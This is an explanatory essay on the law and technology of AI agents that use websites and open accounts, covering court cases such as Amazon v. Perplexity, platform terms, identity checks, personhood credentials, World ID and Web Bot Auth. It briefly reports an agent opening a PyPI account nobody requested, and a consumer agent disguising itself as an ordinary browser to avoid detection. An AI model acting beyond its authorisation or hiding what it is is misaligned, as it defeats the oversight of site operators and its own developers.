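In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, so his improper purpose didn't make the search a crime under the CFAA. The Court described the test as whether the gates are up or down, meaning that a person either may enter that part of the system or may not. Technical barriers such as password prompts count as gates, but the Court left open in a footnote whether contracts and policies do too.

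Anyone can view a public page without logging in. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit concluded, at a preliminary stage, that copying pages open to everyone probably isn't access without authorisation.

A login requirement therefore gives an operator a legal advantage even if it is technically weak. The operator has little chance of using the CFAA against an unwanted visitor to a public page, but *Power Ventures* suggests that it can exclude an outside company from pages behind a login, even if a member has invited that company in.

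### Contracts and logged-in visitors

LinkedIn eventually beat hiQ on a different claim, breach of contract. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts that the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Contractors hired by hiQ to check its data while logged in had created the fake profiles, so hiQ lost partly over accounts that people had opened by hand.

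*Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) shows why it matters whether a visitor is logged in. Bright Data sold information collected from public pages on Facebook and Instagram. It also had accounts on both, and Meta argued that Bright Data had therefore agreed not to collect data automatically. The federal trial judge, Edward Chen, read the terms as covering people's use of the services as account holders, not what Bright Data did while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, so the judge ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim. Meta soon dropped the case.

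The decision depended on the wording of Meta's terms, which Meta has since changed to cover automated collection whether or not the visitor is logged in. The new terms may still not bind a visitor who never opened an account, such as an agent comparing prices on public pages, because that visitor may never have agreed to them. Once the agent logs in, it is using an account whose owner accepted the terms.

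If the agent opened the account, it may have accepted the terms itself by ticking a box. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract formed by software can be valid as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. So an owner who asked for the account would have trouble escaping the terms by saying that the agent ticked the box. It is much less clear whether the terms bind the owner if nobody requested the account.

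### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents on its site about a year before suing. According to SiliconANGLE, Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

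Comet runs on the user's computer like any other browser. When the user asks for a product, the agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser then requests the page from Amazon. Rijo reports that the appeals court found that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is undecided. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems, and from using, creating or taking over Amazon accounts for that purpose, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*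 (2026).

*Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" on appeal. Amazon's case looked much like *Power Ventures*, in which an outside company also carried on with its users' permission after the platform had clearly objected. Perplexity answered that only the users had accessed Amazon's servers. Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity out of concern for other uses of account access. The Knight First Amendment Institute says that a broad reading of the law would threaten the work of journalists and researchers who study online platforms, because they also use tools that depend on people volunteering access to their accounts.

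At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter, and said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Stockopedia published a report of both remarks.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read that word as meaning a person or a company, which excludes an agent "however advanced" it might be. The court also held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions, so it was the user who had accessed them. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

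The judges avoided applying *Power Ventures* by treating it as a case about authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray, they said the earlier court had simply assumed that Power itself had accessed Facebook. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

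This win for the user's side is narrow, because the court didn't hold that people may use any tool they like. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. A footnote also preserves Amazon's power to regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Law professor Eric Goldman quotes it in his comments at the end of McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

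The result also depends on where the browser runs. Some agents use a browser in their developer's data centre, so the developer's machines contact the website. Ropes & Gray warns that this design may lead to a different result, and *Power Ventures* would then be a much closer precedent. The difference hardly matters to the shopper or the shop, since the same agent could place the same order from the same account either way, but it does affect detection. Developers of agents that run on a user's own computer are harder to sue, and Fayolle and colleagues found that these agents were also harder to recognise from network signals than those in data centres.

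The ruling may have moved some of the legal risk from Perplexity to its customers. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. A CFAA claim against a customer seems weak, because customers are allowed into their own accounts and *Van Buren* suggests that using a prohibited tool doesn't make that access unauthorized. A single shopper is also unlikely to cause the required $5,000 of loss, though the basic criminal offence has no such minimum. Breach of contract is easier to argue, but Amazon would more likely suspend the account than sue.

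Goldman sees no easy policy answer. Site operators need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, but they will claim more control than they need if the law supports them. If every site can set binding rules about software, people may accidentally break a contract while doing an ordinary task.

Amazon again asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene, and the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon's, the accusation could undermine the main fact behind the August ruling. The amended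 complaint is the latest reported step. As of early December 2026, the injunction is no longer in effect, and no court appears to have decided whether Perplexity is liable.

An operator that can recognise an agent can block it without first winning a lawsuit. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

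### Opening an account instead of using one

The March injunction mentioned creating accounts, but the dispute was about shoppers who already had them, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning only partly covers registration. If an agent fills in a signup form through its user's browser, the user is presumably again the one accessing the site. The form is a public page, so under *hiQ* accessing it probably requires no permission. It is harder to say whether an account counts as permission if the applicant broke the rules to get it.

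Two trial-court rulings on fake accounts suggest that breaking those rules is not, by itself, a federal hacking crime. In *United States v. Drew* (2009), a jury convicted a woman who had helped set up a MySpace account for an invented teenage boy. The account was used to deceive a 13-year-old girl, who later killed herself. The judge threw out the conviction, reasoning that the law would be too vague to tell people what was criminal if breaching a website's terms were enough. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the judge concluded that researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination would not violate the CFAA by opening fake accounts against the sites' terms.

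Neither ruling binds other courts, and neither involved software opening accounts. They also don't protect anyone from a contract claim, and hiQ later lost one. Mass registration can break other laws too, particularly if the accounts are for fraud.

These cases lead to different results depending on what the agent does and who asked for it.

| What the agent does | Hacking law | Contract |
|---|---|---|
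| Reads public pages without an account | Weak claim after *hiQ* | Weak if nobody accepted the terms |
| Logs in to its user's account from the user's computer | Claim against the developer unlikely to succeed after *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The user's terms apply |
| Logs in from the developer's servers after an objection | Stronger claim under *Power Ventures* | The user's terms apply |
| Opens an account at its user's request | Unsettled, but a breach of terms alone is probably not enough | The user is probably bound |
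| Opens an account nobody requested | Unclear whose intent would count | Unclear whether anybody is bound |

The last row fits the PyPI incident. If an agent is a tool, it can't be the person who intentionally accessed the registry, and Anthropic's staff hadn't meant it to reach the internet. A statute about intentional intrusion fits that kind of accident poorly. A negligence claim against the developer would fit better, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open.

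### What platforms' terms allow

Contract has become the main legal route for operators, so the wording of their terms matters a lot. Amazon has written rules specifically for agents. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* quotes the definition, which covers any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" on someone's behalf. Such software must identify itself at all times and stay away once Amazon has asked it to stop. According to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, it also must not imitate human behaviour or bypass CAPTCHAs, and must answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. ConductAtlas tracks the terms of 352 platforms and lists this provision as unique to Amazon.

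A notice on Amazon's seller forum sets similar rules for businesses that sell through its site. Their agents must identify themselves and stop on request. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* dates the change to March 2026, the month of the injunction.

Other large platforms rely on older rules, written with scripts in mind. Instagram's terms have long barred people from automating account creation without its express permission. LinkedIn's user agreement lets members create a profile only for themselves, as real people, and bans unauthorised bots from using the service. GitHub bans automated registration but lets a human set up a machine account for software to use.

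Taken literally, the bans at Instagram and GitHub cover both an assistant that opens one account at a person's request and a script that opens ten thousand. An honest user can easily follow GitHub's rule by filling in the form and then handing the account to the agent. This takes a few minutes for one account but becomes tedious for a thousand. Instagram can in principle grant permission, but an ordinary person has no obvious way to get it for a single signup.

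Amazon's approach would let it apply different rules to assistants that identify themselves and scripts that hide what they are. It would also let Amazon refuse every assistant that competes with its own. Developers have little reason to make their agents identify themselves if that gets the agents blocked.

### What AI developers let their agents do

AI developers have also set their own limits, and those they published with their first browser agents mostly concern what an agent must leave to its user. When Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer, in October 2024, it said in its documentation that it was limiting the model's ability to create accounts on social media and communication platforms. OpenAI trained Operator, the browser agent it released in January 2025, to hand control back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. When Claude for Chrome launched in August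 2025, it asked users for permission before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data.

None of these launch rules fully covered registration. Anthropic's 2024 limit did not extend to shops or software registries. Operator's practice of handing logins to the user did not clearly cover signup forms, though the user would still have had to solve any CAPTCHA. Claude for Chrome's rule would have applied to most signups indirectly, since nearly every signup form asks for a name or an email address.

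Asking the user first helps with some of the legal problems. If the user confirms that they want the account and accept its terms, the developer has better evidence that the signup is attributable to the user. The confirmation also supports the claim that the user, not the developer, is using the site. Asking would also have stopped the model at PyPI if a person had been there to answer and had said no.

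But these rules require the agent to ask its user for permission, not the website. A user can truthfully confirm that they want a GitHub account, and the agent will still break GitHub's terms by registering it. A developer could prevent this by having its agent check a site's terms before signing up, or by always leaving the final signup step to the user. The second option is simpler and would satisfy more sites, but it would be much less useful to someone who needs an agent because they find the form difficult to use.

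## Identity checks and proof of personhood

A signup form can't show who filled it in, so some operators ask new users for something harder to get than an email address. None of these checks shows that an agent has permission to be on the site, and they vary a lot in how well they support the other four claims.

| Check | Human present | One distinct person | Identity known | Someone accountable |
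|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | No | Weakly | Sometimes, to the phone company | Weakly |
| Payment card | No | Weakly | Usually, to the card's issuer | Partly |
| Identity document and live selfie | During the check, unless faked | If the site looks for duplicates | Yes, unless forged | Yes |
| Device attestation | No | Weakly | No | Weakly |
| Personhood credential | At enrolment only | Yes, within a small limit | Not to the site | Through suspension |

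### Phone numbers and payment cards

*Personhood Credentials* treats a texted code as weak evidence that whoever is signing up has a physical phone, and virtual numbers have made that evidence weaker. Phone numbers also make people easier to track, because most people give the same number to every site.

Experts disagree about whether phone numbers are scarce enough to be useful, but they have different uses in mind. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, calls email addresses and phone numbers "naturally scarce". It wants to limit how much one visitor can do, so a number only has to cost an attacker more than the abuse would earn. *Personhood Credentials* argues that neither is scarce enough to show that two users are different people, which an operator counting votes needs to know. At the Cambridge index's average US price of $0.26 per verification, an attacker could buy a thousand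 votes for about $260 if every code worked.

A site can check identity by charging a payment card or just confirming that it is valid. The bank that issued the card usually knows who its customer is, so a court may be able to trace the holder even if the site can't. But virtual cards let one person present many card numbers, and an agent can enter its owner's card details as easily as the owner can.

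An actual charge is harder to get around. At $5 a month per account, someone with a thousand accounts would pay $5,000 a month. But *Personhood Credentials* points out that fees hit people on low incomes hardest and don't stop abuse that earns more than the fee.

### Identity documents and live selfies

In a document check, the applicant photographs a passport or ID card, then takes a selfie or joins a video call. The site, or a company it hires, examines the document and compares the faces. If the document and the images are genuine, the site knows who the applicant is and that this person was in front of the camera. An honest assistant would have to hand this step to its user, which is a small nuisance when opening one account.

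The site usually receives only pictures of the document and the face, which software can generate. By 2024, according to *Personhood Credentials*, AI tools could produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and attackers could buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Video calls have become weaker evidence too. NIST's guidance suggested asking applicants to move their heads or answer questions to rule out a recording, but AI-generated faces can increasingly do both.

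A face-matching system's false match rate is how often it mistakes one person's face for another's. NIST notes that this rate leaves out deliberate spoofing, so a system that confuses only one pair of strangers in a million could still accept a synthetic face made to match the photo on a forged card. Counts of the forgeries a company has caught are also of limited use, because they leave out the ones that got through. Testers could learn more by submitting known forgeries and measuring the share that pass, along with the share of genuine applicants the system rejects.

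Chips make documents much harder to forge. The chips in electronic passports and some national ID cards hold a name and face image that the issuing state has signed cryptographically, so a forger can't alter either without invalidating the signature. Many American ID cards have no such chip, so online checks of them often rely on a photo or video. Even with a chip, the site has to establish that the person holding the document is its owner.

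### Device attestation

Device attestation relies on secret keys and protected code that manufacturers build into phones and computers. The device uses them to sign a statement about the software it is running. A site that trusts the manufacturer can refuse visitors whose devices can't produce an acceptable statement.

Mozilla describes two attempts to let websites check a visitor's device. Google's Web Environment Integrity would have let sites see which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using, and Google abandoned it in 2023. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, reveal much less. An approved device receives a limited batch of single-use tokens and presents them to websites, which can't link one visit to another.

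Neither system shows that a human is present. An agent running in an approved browser on its user's own laptop would presumably pass, because the laptop and the browser are both genuine. The tokens help because devices are expensive. If each device received ten tokens an hour, someone who wanted 10,000 an hour would need a thousand devices.

The main objection is that manufacturers would gain control over who can use the web. If sites accepted only a list of approved browsers, building a new browser would become nearly impossible. Apple's system also requires the manufacturer to keep ultimate control of the device, and it protects privacy only if the party that vouches for the device and the party that issues the tokens don't work together to track users. Mozilla has an interest in making this objection, since it competes with Apple and Google without controlling a major operating system.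 But the objection holds for ordinary users too, because someone who has installed their own operating system on an old laptop could fail the check without having done anything wrong.

### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood Credentials* sets two requirements for a credential that shows its holder is a person and nothing else. An issuer must give each person at most one, and neither the issuer nor the sites may be able to trace how anyone uses it, even if they pool their records. One possible system works like this:

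1. The applicant gives the issuer evidence of being a real person. This can be an existing identity document, a biometric measurement such as an iris scan, or the word of people whom the issuer already trusts.
2. The issuer checks that this person has not enrolled before. If it relies on passports, it can record that a passport number has been used without recording which credential its owner received.
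3. The applicant's device creates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays secret, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones.
4. When a site asks for the credential, the device proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces the site of this without revealing which key it is.
5. The device also computes a number, called a nullifier, that lets the site recognise a credential it has already seen.

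In simplified form, the nullifier is

n = F(k, s)

where k is the holder's secret, s identifies the site, and F is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. A person who returns to the same forum produces the same n, so the forum can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. At a shop, s is different and so is n, and the forum and the shop can't tell that the two numbers belong to one person. A site that wants to allow three accounts each can count to three.

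This largely solves the problem of distinctness, but it relies on an issuer, the kind of outside authority that Douceur showed to be necessary in practice. *Personhood Credentials* recommends several issuers so that nobody depends on just one, which means a person can hold several credentials. If a site accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, an attacker who wants a thousand accounts needs credentials from at least 334 people.

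If an issuer protects privacy by keeping no record of who received which credential, it can't tell which one to cancel when a user loses theirs. It can give users backup codes, or make credentials expire quickly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Quick expiry also makes honest holders renew more often.

### Whether the evidence must come from outside the session

The case for personhood credentials starts with the clicks, text, images and video that a site receives. If software can produce all of these as well as a person can, evidence that a person is there has to come from outside the session. *Personhood Credentials* bases that evidence on two things it says AI can't do: pass as a person in the physical world and forge advanced cryptography.

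Software can't yet do everything a person can do online, but the premise will probably come true, because agents have been getting better at passing both puzzles and behavioural checks. The claim about cryptography depends on certain mathematical problems having no known efficient solution. Issuers would need to keep checking that this is still the case as AI systems get better at mathematics.

A bigger weakness is that the argument shows that outside evidence is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. Enrolment shows that a person was present at the time. After that, the site receives only a proof, and an agent with access to the private key can send the same one. To show that a person is present now, the issuer would have to tie each use to a live person, for instance with a face check on a trusted camera, which brings back device attestation and its problems.

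The evidence for enrolment also has to come from outside the session. If an issuer accepts a photograph of a passport over the internet, a forger can attack enrolment just as they could any other document check. Reading the passport's chip or meeting the applicant in person at least avoids forged pictures.

The argument is stronger when a site needs to know that each account belongs to a different person, which no test of human presence can establish. A site that must limit each person to one vote would need outside evidence even if AI agents didn't exist.

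### World ID

The best-known attempt at proof of personhood is World ID. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, formerly called Worldcoin. Its main device, the Orb, is about the size of a football and photographs a person's irises. The system turns the image into a code and checks that nobody with a matching code has already enrolled. *Personhood Credentials*, whose lead contributors include OpenAI staff, discloses the connection with Altman and states that it does not endorse World ID.

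Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of World ID verification from which each site can choose: a selfie, a government ID and an iris scan by the Orb. A selfie taken on the user's own phone is the kind of evidence that AI can increasingly fake, so a World ID badge is much weaker evidence that the user is a person if the site accepts the lowest level.

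World reported that about 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, including roughly 1.1 million in North America. That is well under 1% of the continent's population, so an American site that required World ID would turn away nearly everyone. World also reported more than 450 million uses, or about 25 per person, but didn't break the figure down by site.

World's growth appears to have slowed sharply. World announced 6 million signups in July 2024, and Eightco Holdings (2025), which invests in World's cryptocurrency, gave a total of 16.9 million in September 2025. That is a gain of about 780,000 people a month. Over the next six and a half months, World gained about 150,000 a month, though the announcements may not all count the same thing. Eightco also gave a goal of 100 million within a year, which would have required nearly 7 million a month.

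Well-known companies have nevertheless begun to use World ID. Tinder gives verified users a badge in Japan and the United States, and Docusign has been testing it for electronic signatures. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reported in October that Zoom, Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck were adopting the technology. On Zoom, a blue badge shows that a participant is human and is who they claim to be. The system compares the image the Orb took at enrolment, a live selfie and the video that the other participants see. This is much better evidence that a person is present than a stored credential, but the participant gives up anonymity on that call.

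World also has financial reasons to enrol as many people as possible. In July, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors had bought tokens they could not sell for 12 months. One investor, Bain Capital Crypto, is an affiliate of one of the firms that adopted the system in October. That firm's adoption is therefore weaker evidence of the technology's value than adoption by a company with no stake in it would be.

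Regulators in several countries have objected to how World collects iris scans:

- In October 2025, the Philippines ordered it to stop processing biometric data. OECD's *Philippines Halts AI Iris-Scanning Over Data Privacy Violations* (2025) lists invalid consent, a lack of transparency and excessive data collection among the regulator's findings.
- Colombia ordered a shutdown the same month, citing five violations of its data protection law, according to Biometric Update.
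- In November 2025, Thailand ordered the company to delete 1.2 million scans, as The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025) reported.
- Kenya's regulator found that the company had not assessed the privacy risks before scanning people, and that paying them in cryptocurrency meant their consent was not voluntary, according to Biometric Update.
- In February 2026, Spain warned the company that its planned relaunch there could break European data protection law. PPC Land (2026) notes that this was neither a fine nor a finding of a violation.

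World's defence is mainly technical. Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, told Fortune that people don't have to give the company their photo and that "everything is open source and auditable". World also uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties jointly compare iris codes without any of them seeing a whole code. This protects the codes as long as the parties don't combine what they hold. These measures don't address the Kenyan objection, which was about why people had agreed to the scan.

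### Credentials that only limit rates

Many sites only need to stop one visitor from making 10,000 requests, and don't need to know that each visitor is a different person. Anonymous credentials can limit requests without iris scans. The best-established system is Privacy Pass, which began in 2018 to spare users of the privacy network Tor from repeated CAPTCHAs. A visitor solves one CAPTCHA and receives several single-use tokens, then uses one at a later site instead of solving another CAPTCHA. The later site can check that the token is valid but can't connect it to the person who received it.

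Privacy Pass is already widely used in the background. Mozilla reports that Apple uses it for its Private Relay service, Chrome for hiding network addresses and the search engine Kagi for private searches. The site sysdesign-wiki, which summarises companies' engineering posts, gives a second-hand figure of around a billion tokens a day, which doesn't show how many people use it.

Ordinary tokens are hard to take back once issued. A newer design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, puts a hidden counter in the credential. For example, a visitor might start with ten credits, and opening an account might require five. The site checks that the visitor has enough without seeing the balance, deducts five and returns an updated credential. It can give credits back to visitors who behave well, or refuse to return the credential to those who don't. Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* that Cloudflare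 and Google are exploring this design to limit AI agents, and that Chrome and Firefox are exploring similar technology for the web. The designs are still drafts at the IETF, the internet's main standards body.

Agents make limits on individual users more useful. An AI company may have millions of subscribers but only forty who send agents to a particular forum. If the forum limits only the company's total traffic, it can't tell whether one of those forty made nearly all the visits. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) proposes giving each subscriber an anonymous credential so that the forum can limit each one separately.

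In June 2026, Mozilla proposed a broader system called PACT, which it had begun sketching with Cloudflare, Chrome and others. Any site could vouch for its users, for example because they pay for a subscription or have a verified phone number. The user's browser would exchange this endorsement for a credential at another site, which would learn only that a site it trusts had vouched for the visitor. An agent could use its user's credential, and the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved.

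To protect privacy, PACT hides from a site who vouched for a visitor, so the site has to give every newcomer the same starting limit. If it trusts both a $5 subscription and a $0.10 phone check, attackers will choose the phone check, and the limit has to be low enough to cope with them. Honest subscribers start with the same low limit, though good behaviour can raise it. One person can also collect endorsements from many sites, so PACT can't guarantee one vote per person.

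Cloudflare presents anonymous credentials as a way for the web to be decentralised, anonymous and accountable at once, even though, under Cloudflare's own trilemma, a system can have only two of the three. If most sites trusted only two or three large issuers, the system would remain anonymous and accountable but hardly be decentralised.

### Lent, sold and delegated credentials

People can lend or sell their personhood credentials, and attackers can steal them. *Personhood Credentials* argues that limits on issuing and using credentials make this expensive. If each person can get only one credential from each issuer, few are available to buy, and anyone who sells theirs gives up their own access. If a site allows only one account per credential, a buyer gets at most one account there from each purchase.

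Limiting each credential to one account per site would work well on a single site, but less well across many. If renting a credential costs $20, a thousand accounts on one site cost $20,000, compared with about $100 for a thousand British phone verifications. But someone who uses the same credential on 200 sites pays $0.10 per account, the same as the average British verification. The sites can't link a credential's uses, which protects honest holders' privacy but also keeps the sites from detecting people who rent credentials in bulk and use each one on many sites.

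The price might also be low, since a person who never uses these sites loses little by selling their access to them. Kenya's complaint about payments suggests that some people enrolled mainly for the money, and they might sell a credential for the same reason. Periodic checks that the original holder still controls the credential would make it less valuable to a buyer. Easy recovery would also help, because the seller could take the credential back. But if recovery is too easy, people may use it to get extra credentials.

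Handing a credential to an agent is less of a problem, and *Personhood Credentials* treats it as a benefit. The credential would show that a real person stands behind the agent, and a site could suspend that person if the agent caused harm. The site could then hold someone accountable without requiring a human to be present, much as GitHub does with machine accounts. The credential doesn't help a dating site that wants people to write their own messages, because an agent can take over after signup. The paper notes that such a site would still have to look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours.

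### Issuers' power and people without credentials

An issuer can refuse to enrol someone, and a government could keep credentials from its critics. An issuer can also create credentials for people who don't exist, which would be hard to spot from outside because a site can't tell a fake holder from any other anonymous one. Proponents suggest independent audits, open-source software, shared governance and a choice of issuers as safeguards. Audits are the most relevant defence against fake holders. A choice of issuers helps someone whom one issuer has refused, but it also gives a dishonest issuer more sites to exploit if those sites accept every credential.

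About 850 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, have no official identity document. *Personhood Credentials* argues that because nearly everyone has a fingerprint or an iris, a credential that didn't depend on documents could include people whom existing checks exclude. They would still need a scanner nearby. In April, World was planning to put most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles within about ten minutes of one of its Orb scanners, but that wouldn't help refugees in rural camps.

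Sites could offer people without credentials another way in. PACT, for example, would fall back on CAPTCHAs or ordinary account creation. But an agent that can solve the CAPTCHA can use the fallback too, so a site gains almost no protection if both routes give the same access. To be better protected, it would have to give people who use the fallback less access at first, and many of them would be the people with the fewest alternatives.

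### Effects on anonymity

Some people may speak less freely if they have to show a credential, even one that conceals their name. They would have to trust cryptography that few of them can check, and sites could still track them through their browsers. A dishonest site could also ask users to "confirm" their credential by uploading an identity document. Proponents argue that without personhood credentials, more sites may demand identity documents to tell people from software, which would reveal far more than a credential does.

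The comparison is fair for a site that would otherwise require a passport, but on a forum that now requires only an email address, a credential would be an extra requirement. Making it optional may not help much. *Personhood Credentials* predicts that once trustworthy owners start verifying their agents, people will become suspicious of unverified ones. Humans who choose not to verify could face the same suspicion, and the paper acknowledges that others may discount what they say.

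A strict limit of one account per person would also affect people who keep a second account for harmless reasons. A site could allow two or three accounts per credential and still stop someone from opening a thousand. It would then need a separate limit on votes, because one person could vote from several accounts. The site could ask for the credential when someone votes and accept each credential only once per poll, without learning which accounts belong to the same person.

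## Ways for an agent to say what it is

An agent gains little by disclosing that it is software if sites refuse it either way. One of the two letters that Schneier published in September 2026 is about this problem. Its writer claims to be an AI agent running as an instance of Anthropic's model Claude. It says its operator gave it a server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It says the operator also forbade it to use the operator's identity, forge documents, get around identity checks, or claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

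The writer, an AI agent, says that in twenty hours it never reached an identity check because other barriers stopped it first. CAPTCHAs kept it off several social networks and a newsletter service. Other sites objected to its network address because it belonged to a data centre. A forum deleted one of its posts because the account was less than a week old. The writer declares itself an AI at the start of everything it posts, but says it gets the same refusals as a bot that doesn't disclose what it is.

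Schneier acknowledged that a person might be behind the letter. The writer also says that Hacker News refused its address and, a line later, that the site let it register. Even if the story is true, it supports less than the writer claims. A CAPTCHA on a signup form comes before the visitor's first post, so those sites never saw the declaration. The agent also never reached an identity check, so its experience can't show that such checks are weak. But the complaint about incentives is plausible, because an ordinary signup form has nowhere for an agent to declare itself. Slides on reCAPTCHA published by the IETF make a similar point from the defenders' side, describing agents as "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems put a lot of effort into spotting automation.

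### Why a name is not enough

Software usually sends its name when it requests a web page, but it can send any name. In one week in October, a fake agent made 414,210 visits to one marketplace's sign-in page, all of which failed, Pogorelec reports from data collected by the security firm Cequence. That was about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted from all genuine agents across five industries that week. The attackers wanted to take over existing accounts, but a signup form that gave visitors using an agent's name an easier route would probably attract impostors too.

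Real agents also have reasons to hide what they are. In September, Cequence noticed new traffic at a large telecom carrier. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. A consumer agent was signing in, reviewing bills and adding phones to shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The disguise became apparent when a new version of the browser came out. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to switch, but 98% of this traffic switched in about 48 hours, as if one operator had updated a whole fleet. Cequence scored the activity as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let it continue under monitoring.

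The agent might have been blocked if it had identified itself as an AI. Neely (2026) summarises reports that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab now keep agents out of customer accounts, citing security, and that Delta stops them from booking tickets (*Websites are closing their doors to AI agents*, The Verge).

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that backs up an agent's name with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works like this:

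1. The agent's operator creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a web address, normally a fixed location on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address of the public key. The signature covers the name of the site and carries an expiry time, which should be no more than 24 hours away.
3. The site fetches the public key on the first visit, keeps a copy, and uses it to check the signature. A company such as Cloudflare can do this for the site.
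4. The site applies its own policy to that address. It may admit the agent, limit it or block it.

An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

A valid signature of this kind proves that someone holding a key from that address signed the request. Supporters often describe it as showing who operates an agent, but Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent" or about whether the agent is harmless. A site can conclude that the agent belongs to OpenAI only if it already knows that OpenAI controls the domain. If the domain is unfamiliar, the site learns only that the same stranger has come back, which is roughly what a password proves about an account holder. The stranger can also abandon the domain and start again with another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for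 honest agents whose operators want them to be recognised.

A signature also doesn't show that a user asked for the account or agreed to the site's terms. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that these systems will let a site identify who is making a request but not determine whether to allow it.

An agent's signature doesn't have to cover the body of a request, which usually carries the text entered in a signup form. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. Someone who intercepts a signed request may also be able to reuse the signature on the same site until it expires. Short lifetimes reduce that risk, and *web-bot-auth* reports that Cloudflare recommends about a minute. A site that accepts signed signups would do well to require agents to sign the form's contents too.

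### Showing that a person sent the agent

An agent's users all reach a site under the same signature. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that sites are losing the ability to see the people behind this traffic. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that Cloudflare now gives its customers a scrambled identifier for each user of an agent, so that a site can block one abusive user without blocking everyone else. The identifier helps with accountability, but it doesn't show what the user has agreed to.

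A delegation credential is a signed statement that a particular person has allowed an agent to act for them. *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) describes a version that WorkOS, a company that sells login software, released in May. The agent's provider already knows who the user is and, once the user consents, signs a statement that the agent is acting for them. The site checks the signature, finds the user's account or opens a new one, and gives the agent a credential with limited permissions. The user can later withdraw consent through the provider.

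A site that doesn't trust the provider can ask the user to pass a six-digit code to the agent. This shows about as much as an ordinary email check.

The signed statement is only as reliable as the provider that issues it. If a provider lets one person open a thousand accounts, that person can appear on other sites as a thousand different users. PyPI had the same weakness when it accepted addresses from a lax email provider. A site can avoid this by trusting only providers that limit or verify accounts, though it then has to find out which ones do.

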